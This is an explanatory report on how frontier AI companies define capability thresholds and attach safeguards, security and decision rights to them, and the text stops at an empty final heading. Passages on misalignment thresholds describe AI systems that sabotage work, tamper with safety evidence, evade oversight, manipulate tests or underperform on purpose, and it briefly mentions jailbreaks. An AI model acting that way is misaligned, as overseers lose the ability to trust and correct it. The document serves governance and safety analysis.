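# How frontier AI companies use capability levels and thresholds to decide what to test and what to do

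## What a capability framework is and who takes part

A capability framework is a document in which an AI company names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire and sets out what it will do if a model acquires them. The companies that write these documents build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most advanced in the world. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three address very large-scale harm, such as from biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) focused on events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and left bias and misinformation to its other work.

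### The if-then commitment

A capability framework centres on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Its example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company would have to ensure that determined users could not get this advice from the model. It would also have to stop terrorists from obtaining the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds them may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. If the company could not do both, it should not deploy or even store the model.

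The conditional form lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who expects them never can both accept the promise, since the second person thinks it will require little more than the testing. The promise also gives a company a list of safeguards to build and a reason to start early. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes much the same case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when it was called ARC Evals. It adds that the evaluations must be sufficiently accurate, which is hard to achieve. A test that misses a dangerous ability never triggers the promised response, while a test that often raises false alarms delays harmless work. METR could not promise that anyone would find measures that avoid both problems.

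### From threat to action: an invented case

A company worried about attacks on water utilities, for example, starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI system could lead to serious harm. Few people can break into a water utility's control system, because finding the flaws and chaining them together takes years of experience. A model that supplied that experience would greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

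From this account the company derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will do something new. The model reaches the threshold if it enables a person with basic programming skills to take control of a typical utility's pumps. Nobody can test that on a working utility, so the company's evaluators build a replica network, divide the attack into ten stages and recruit forty volunteers with basic programming skills. Half of them get a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and half get only a search engine. The replica is easier to attack than a real utility's network, and the next round of testing is months away, so the company also sets an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The alert threshold is an average of five stages completed by the volunteers with the model, and the company will respond if they reach it.

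They complete six, and the others complete two. This finding is narrow, because no volunteer has taken over a real waterworks and the evaluators do not know whether any could. The evaluators can report only that the model helped a great deal and that they can no longer rule out that it has reached the threshold.

The chief executive, who has authority over the release, then decides to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold. The company takes the actions it wrote down in advance. It holds the release until it has monitoring that catches such requests, moves the weights to more secure storage, and runs the test again on the protected version.

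Google DeepMind (2024) followed roughly this order in its first framework. It identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then defined each threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Its "early warning evaluations" correspond to the five-stage mark in the invented case. They are meant to leave a safety buffer so that a model does not cross the real threshold between one round of tests and the next.

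An error early in the chain is hard to notice later. For example, if a company tests for an attack on a waterworks when an attack on hospitals is more likely, even a perfect test on a replica waterworks would be falsely reassuring.

### Capability, propensity and two kinds of risk

The company wanted to measure capability, so the volunteers used a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Capability is what a model can do when someone works hard to bring it out, while propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write working attack code but declines 999 in 1,000 requests for it has the capability but a low propensity to use it. Thresholds for misuse mostly concern capability, since people can get around refusals with a clever prompt or by stealing the model's weights.

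Propensity matters more when the model itself might start the harmful act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for additional, dependable evidence that models at its highest level of danger would not start such acts unless someone explicitly told them to.

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. In 2023, OpenAI called these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" risk, and planned to run the same evaluations on each model with and without safeguards. It would base the security around a model's weights on inherent risk, because a thief could strip the safeguards away. It would deploy a model only if its residual risk was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer to the public through OpenAI's own servers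 and still need strong security around its weights.

### Why a ranked scale is not a measurement in units

Those grades run from Low through Medium and High to Critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model helped existing experts create a known threat. A High model helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new one. A model could count as Critical in several ways, such as completing the whole engineering process without human involvement once connected to the right equipment.

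Few people would dispute the order of the levels, but the steps between them don't measure a single quantity. From Medium to High, the main change is in who can use the model's help, while at Critical there may be no human involved at all. This means nobody can conclude from the scale that High is twice as dangerous as Medium, or that a model is 60 percent of the way to Critical. Levels can't be averaged across categories either, so a model rated High in persuasion and Low in cybersecurity is not Medium overall.

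OpenAI's rules used conditions such as "medium or below", which require levels to be ranked but not measured in units. The company's procedures applied as soon as any one category became more severe, so it never had to add categories together. Some thresholds do contain numbers. Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of one of its levels for AI research. Such a figure makes one threshold easier to locate, but it does not measure the distance to the next. OpenAI described its own estimates of where the levels fall as speculative.

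### Who defines, measures, decides and oversees

The framework owner is the company that writes the framework and can change it. An evaluator measures the model. An executive decides what to do about the result, and a board or a regulator oversees the executive.

Under OpenAI's 2023 document, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended a response. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. The company's leadership appointed the advisory group and could also decide without it. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, keeps the basic arrangement, in which the group recommends, leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

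So the same company often defines the danger, measures it and decides what to do about it. The executive who rules on a test result is also responsible for the product's commercial success, employs the people who ran the test, and has a large say in how the threshold is worded. External evaluators, bodies outside the company that test a model or review the company's evidence, can reduce the company's control over this process, but usually on the company's terms. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

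Some companies divide the work differently from OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, includes passages on who holds which role. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee provides oversight and also makes the final decision. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates the final decision on release to the chief scientist.

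Regulators became involved late. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR also excerpts, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers must describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but they still set the thresholds themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers company organisation in more detail. Its signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring that work and providing assurance about it, and to spread those duties across levels from the board to operational teams.

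### How the frameworks began

Anthropic published the first framework from a major AI company on 19 September 2023. It credits the original suggestion to the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals. A week later, ARC Evals described what such a framework should contain: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections a developer needs, the tests that give early warning, what the developer will do if protections don't keep up with capabilities, and a way for others to check that the developer keeps its commitments. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

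Anthropic loosely modeled its scale on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 covered systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. The company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic noted that the analogy is imperfect because the highest biosafety levels include pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels describe systems nobody had yet built. It therefore defined level 3 in advance and promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

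OpenAI's beta framework followed on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind's on 17 May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Google DeepMind had not yet matched safeguards to thresholds and would choose them case by case.

Four days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. Under the text published by the UK government, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme, it commits not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy saved in December 2025, lists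 twelve companies that have published a framework. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none, and IBM and Samsung had issued documents that METR lists separately.

### What twelve companies' frameworks contain

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. The March 2025 edition covered the same companies, so comparing the two sets of counts shows what changed over the nine months between them.

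| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Elicitation of a model's full ability in tests | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
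| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | none |

Six companies had all nine elements in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere had four. Every company promised safeguards, internal accountability and future updates. Fewer made commitments that could stop a project. The least common element was elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability during a test. Five companies had not clearly committed to it. Without elicitation, a test can underestimate a model and wrongly place it below a threshold.

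The counts show whether a framework includes an element, but the elements counted vary a good deal. The count for halting development includes G42, which "must" pause further capabilities development if it cannot reach the security level that a model requires. It also includes NVIDIA, based on a sentence about having mechanisms to pause "when necessary", although NVIDIA has no capability thresholds to determine when a pause is necessary. xAI is among the nine companies counted as having capability thresholds, but the numerical limits that METR quotes from xAI's framework concern behaviour. One is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, and the other is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

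The comparison is also out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind issued version 3.1, which adds a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

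## Defining the levels and thresholds

Companies define a threshold by working backwards from a harm to the model capability that could lead to it. A typical threshold, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Defining such a threshold takes several decisions, which the main companies have made differently.

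### From a harm to a worded level

The company first decides how bad an outcome has to be for its framework to cover it. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It deliberately set the bar that high and deals with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic" risks, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems, but contains no general figure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates severe harm from significant harm, without a figure for either.

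Next, the company identifies the ways a model could cause the harm, because it can set thresholds only for the paths it has thought of. In the hypothetical water utility case, an attacker has to get into the utility's network, find flaws in the control system, combine them into a working attack and keep the operators from noticing in time. OpenAI records such paths in a threat model, which its Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves.

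The company then identifies the minimal set of abilities that the path requires from a model, as Google DeepMind does. It can list everything the path requires and remove whatever the attacker can already do with ordinary tools. For example, a person with basic programming skills may be able to enter the network with published software, so the model would only have to find the flaws and combine them. A dangerous model can fall short of the threshold if the company includes an ability the attacker doesn't need, and harmless models will reach it if the company omits one the attacker does need. When several paths lead to the same harm, the company should base the threshold on the path that requires the least from the model.

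How much help a model adds depends on who the attacker is and which tools they are assumed to have already. An experienced attacker already knows how to combine flaws, so a model might add only speed. If the assumed tools include last year's AI models, this year's model may add very little for anyone. A threshold therefore needs to specify the attacker and the baseline, which is the set of tools the model is compared with. Otherwise, two evaluators could get identical results from the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

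The last step in defining a threshold is to word it. "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can achieve because of a model, and "counterfactual" assistance is help they would not otherwise have had. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons requires "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's requires that a system "significantly help". Neither company gives a number, so someone has to judge whether the test results show enough help to meet the threshold.

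### Which risks get a threshold

OpenAI applies a test before it sets thresholds for a kind of danger at all. Since April 2025 it has tracked a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
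3. Severe: the harm meets OpenAI's figure for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using only existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for setting High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI placed several other dangers in "Research Categories", which it studies without setting these thresholds.

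OpenAI's 2023 framework defined levels for persuasion, but the company removed the category in 2025. It argued that the risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them need a response from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that society has to respond but thinks OpenAI must still do its part. He also recalls that the 2023 framework defined Critical persuasion as a model's ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. It is hard to see why such a model would fall below OpenAI's bar for severity.

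The case for requiring measurability is that a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model reaches it. But how hard a danger is to measure has no bearing on how much damage it can do. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, although a nuclear weapon plainly meets its standard for severity. As a result, the framework no longer contains a nuclear threshold that would hold back a release. OpenAI explained that fissile material is hard to get and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still builds its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons, tests those refusals, and plans to consult the US government.

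Google DeepMind kept a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company labels this level exploratory and warns that it may change the definition substantially. It also describes the harm from manipulation as comparatively slow, which would count against including it under OpenAI's fifth criterion. The provisional threshold still commits the company to looking for the danger, although any early result will be open to dispute.

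### Chemical and biological weapons at three companies

All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so this is the best domain for comparing their wording. Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Severity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | OpenAI's general figure for severe harm | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
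| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | For new threats, comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' most dangerous class | None in the wording of the level |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's reference scenarios | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |
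| Google DeepMind, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's reference scenarios | Severe, with no figure | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the wording of the threshold |
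| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and deploying new weapons without one of the few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The companies differ in what they change from one level to the next. Google DeepMind keeps the actor the same and increases the harm. OpenAI moves from a novice user and a known threat to an expert user and a new threat, or to no human involvement at all. Anthropic also moves from known weapons to new ones, but its second threshold concerns a funded team that lacks a top specialist.

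The same name can mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind's Critical level concerns help for people with limited resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Google DeepMind uses "Tracked" for a lower level, while OpenAI uses it for a whole subject area.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the less capable actor by training, while Google DeepMind uses resources. On a plain reading, a chemist with a doctorate and very little money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. The companies also differ on the more capable actor. A model that could help a leading specialist invent a new weapon, without being able to replace one, might meet OpenAI's wording for Critical but not Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind has no level in this domain for well-resourced teams.

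Companies that agree about the actor can still differ on how severe the harm must be. Suppose a model enables a science graduate with little money to make and use a known chemical agent that could kill a few dozen people. The model would fit the literal wording of OpenAI's High level, which mentions only "known biological or chemical threats", although OpenAI tracks the category because of harms to thousands. Google DeepMind might count the harm as significant but not severe, so the model would reach its Tracked level. The model would probably reach neither of Anthropic's thresholds, because Anthropic does not count a few dozen deaths as a catastrophe.

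A fixed baseline helps a company notice gradual change. If evaluators compared each model with the tools available a year earlier, each might add too little to reach the threshold, however much the total help had grown since 2021. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year. By late 2026, a model can reach a threshold set against the tools of 2021 while adding nothing to what other companies' models already provide. Companies consider that possibility separately, when they judge marginal risk. Anthropic uses 2023 models as its baseline, so help that those models could already give does not count toward the threshold. The practical difference from a 2021 baseline may be small, since OpenAI still judged in April 2025 that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks.

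Even within one company, the meaning of a level can change. In 2023, OpenAI could rate a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat. Since 2025, High has covered only help for novices with known threats, and help for experts with new threats counts as Critical if the threat is highly dangerous. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its wording on novel weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it was still using the existing thresholds, and rated a new model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Anyone comparing two ratings therefore needs to know the date of each framework as well as the company's name.

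### Thresholds that depend on use or stealth

Weapons thresholds concern what people could do with a model. The companies also worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The danger from these systems depends on their access as well as their capabilities, because a capable system without access to anything important can do little damage.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers both what a system can do and how it is used. People must rely heavily on the system, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets. It must also have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. A system with these features reaches the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. This only has to be plausible "if directed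 toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident, so a system can reach the threshold without being inclined to sabotage anything. Evidence about its inclinations matters later, when a developer argues that the system is safe to use.

Two copies of the same model can fall on different sides of this threshold. One that suggests recipes to customers has no sensitive access, while another may write and check the code that trains the company's next model. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety. A company can therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility. Testing the model before release cannot detect this change, so the company also has to track how its staff use the model.

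A model reaches Google DeepMind's corresponding level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, when it has enough of both abilities that, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to find and use relevant details of the setting the model operates in.

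Because of the phrase "cannot rule out", whether a model reaches the level depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. If the tests are too weak to settle the matter, the model counts as having reached the level, so doubt leads to more caution. However, the company decides when it has ruled something out, and test results are especially hard to trust in this domain. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model stealthy enough to be dangerous might also be able to appear harmless in tests.

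Google DeepMind considers access later, when it assesses the remaining risk from uses such as building internal security systems. OpenAI has no separate misalignment threshold, but it lists deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards among its Research Categories. Its planned requirement for a report on safeguards against misalignment applies once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, so a deceptive model without either rating would not trigger it.

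### Few levels or many

OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two remaining levels, High and Critical, as thresholds tied to specific commitments. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones. Each extra level also adds work, since someone has to define it, test for it and decide what to do when a model reaches it.

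Mowshowitz concedes that Low and Medium arguably had no function, because every decent model was by then at least Medium and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release Medium models. He would have kept them anyway because they helped people think about how models differed. He treats the levels as a scale from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for Critical. The decimals suggest more precision than a ranked scale can have, but his argument for keeping the lower levels doesn't depend on equal steps. When a model moves from Low to Medium, readers can see that something has changed before any safeguard becomes compulsory. With only High and Critical, they couldn't distinguish between models below High.

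By contrast, Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it had sharpened its Critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Seven months later, it added Tracked levels for lesser but still significant risks, to which it applies its process proportionately. A model that reaches a Tracked level may already pose a significant risk, whereas an alert threshold serves only as a warning.

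Anthropic gradually gave up its single numbered scale. Its AI Safety Levels at first classified both models and their safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards, so that it could match them to particular capabilities instead of broad classes of model. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be far more dangerous in one domain than in another, and a single number for the whole model hides the difference. Separate thresholds are more accurate, but outsiders have to read each one to learn how a model is classified.

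### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to be hurt, which is presumably what the public cares about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers stating the acceptable risk directly, using a risk threshold that limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a company might require that its system raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

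Other industries set numerical thresholds for risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A company could use such a limit to derive a capability threshold. In the water-utility case, it might decide that its model should add no more than a 1 percent chance per year of a successful attack. For small numbers, the calculation is roughly:

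added risk per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

If twenty people try each year, the model can raise the success rate of each attempt by at most 0.01 ÷ 20, or 1 in 2,000. If two hundred people try, the limit falls to 1 in 20,000. The company has little idea which number is right, and the choice changes its threshold tenfold. Its trial had only twenty volunteers in each group, far too few to detect a change of 1 in 2,000.

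Koessler and colleagues regard this unreliability as the main objection to risk thresholds. They add that companies may be tempted to produce artificially low estimates to stay under a firm limit, and that someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to treat uncertainty. In favour of risk thresholds, they argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. A common limit also helps a company divide its safety effort consistently between dangers, and lets it change its safeguards as long as the risk stays below the limit.

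As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would use thresholds based on training computing power only to select models for closer study, because computing power is easy to measure early but is a very imperfect sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act has one such threshold, and presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept.

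In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The three companies' frameworks now refer to risk more often but still don't state what likelihood of harm is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which specifies a severity but no probability. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". Anthropic promises to analyse the risk left after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it.

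Google DeepMind's Critical level for weapons mixes the two approaches. It requires uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Evaluators can test the uplift, but they can't find the number of likely attackers by testing the model. Someone has to estimate that number before the company can say whether the model has reached the level.

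### Precise tests or broad descriptions

A company can define a threshold as a particular score on a particular test, or it can describe the dangerous ability and decide later what evidence to use. A fixed score lets outsiders check whether the company kept its commitment, and it prevents executives from reinterpreting the threshold when a release depends on it.

Anthropic began with prespecified evaluations but abandoned them in October 2024. It had found that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Instead, it required itself to make a positive case that a model is far enough below the threshold. The 2026 policy relies even more on argument. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.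 It acknowledges that developers may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI combines broad thresholds with preset scores on automated tests. A score above the preset mark indicates that a model may have reached a threshold. The framework explains what High means, but as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, it gives no details of the tests, so readers can't tell which results would indicate that a model may have reached that level.

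Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. A low score on a hard test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but once models score near the top, the test no longer shows a limit to what they can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the frameworks, since companies partly justify releases by pointing to such limits. One option it raises is testing models on unsolved problems. If a framework defined its threshold by a test that no longer shows a limit, the company would need to rewrite it, but a broad description of the same danger would still apply.

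The most precise proposal so far came in November 2026 from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators take the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the loss, and perplexity is its exponential, so lower values mean better prediction. Developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's loss had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, but Pachocki did not specify a first limit.

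Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, Mint's *Explained* reported. Companies measure perplexity on different data, the number does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also does not reflect the large gains models make when they reason step by step before answering.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said loss reflects only the first stage of training and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported his figures comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many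 capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit that applied at a loss of 0.89 or lower would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that developers could game a limit on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning. He would combine capability indexes with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors working inside the companies. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but someone has to decide how to weigh the measures when their results conflict.

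## Attaching actions and decision rights to each level

A threshold has no effect until a company decides what to do when a model reaches it. The company also has to decide when the action applies and who can approve or waive it. It can act at four main stages: during training, during use by its own staff, at release to customers, and for as long as it stores the weights.

Different dangers begin at different stages. In the hypothetical water-utility case, customers can't misuse the model until the company releases it, so the company can wait until then to monitor their requests. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place during training. If the model might attack a network on its own, the danger begins when employees connect it to one, even if the company never sells it.

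### Conditions for release

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High level, the model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to that harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a result it must achieve. They put the evidence in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. In the water-utility case, the staff might find that attackers could get help by disguising their requests as homework. They could train a second model to detect such requests, and require it to catch a set share of disguised requests that hired testers write.

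OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs different evidence. Testers can measure how much effort it takes to get around a refusal, while a claim about monitoring depends partly on how quickly staff respond to an alert. These methods replaced OpenAI's 2023 plan to run the same capability tests with and without safeguards, which it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question will score badly on such a test, even if an attacker could get dangerous help from it with a better prompt.

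Google DeepMind requires a residual risk assessment for any model at a Tracked or Critical level. At a Critical level it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe in a given use. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If there have been few attempts, it may accept weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a familiar kind of misuse, but a low number of past attempts is poor evidence about a model that makes an attack possible for the first time.

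Google DeepMind starts to respond before a model reaches a Critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This allows the company to correct a threshold it set too low, but the company also decides whether the model is far enough from the level, so it can respond to an alert by raising the threshold.

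For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous material) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get around them reliably. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons continuously, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons.

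### Security for the weights

Security requirements are easiest to compare on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at security level 1 (SL1) should be able to stop amateurs, and one at SL5 should be able to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical levels. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level 2+, which it added to the scale. Level 2+ builds on level 2 with measures such as background checks and simulated attacks by skilled testers, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The company recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

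These choices depend on more than severity. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only security level 2+, because defenders can automate their work too, society can adapt after a theft, and stricter security would slow innovation. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends stricter security despite the slower innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model to quickly develop far more powerful ones.

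The security levels are not strictly binding. Google can continue with a different level if it considers that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

OpenAI's security standard for High models is a list of practices rather than a level on RAND's scale. The list includes multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows these practices more easily than whether it could stop a criminal syndicate, but a company could follow all of them and still be unable to stop a determined attacker.

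Anthropic recommends that the industry provide security roughly at SL4 once models can help with novel weapons or automate research. For novel weapons, its own plan promises only that protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that large numbers of people are more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft of the model. That argument concerned weapons that people with basic training could make. It is weaker for novel weapons, because a team with millions of dollars can try to recruit an insider.

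### Internal use and further training

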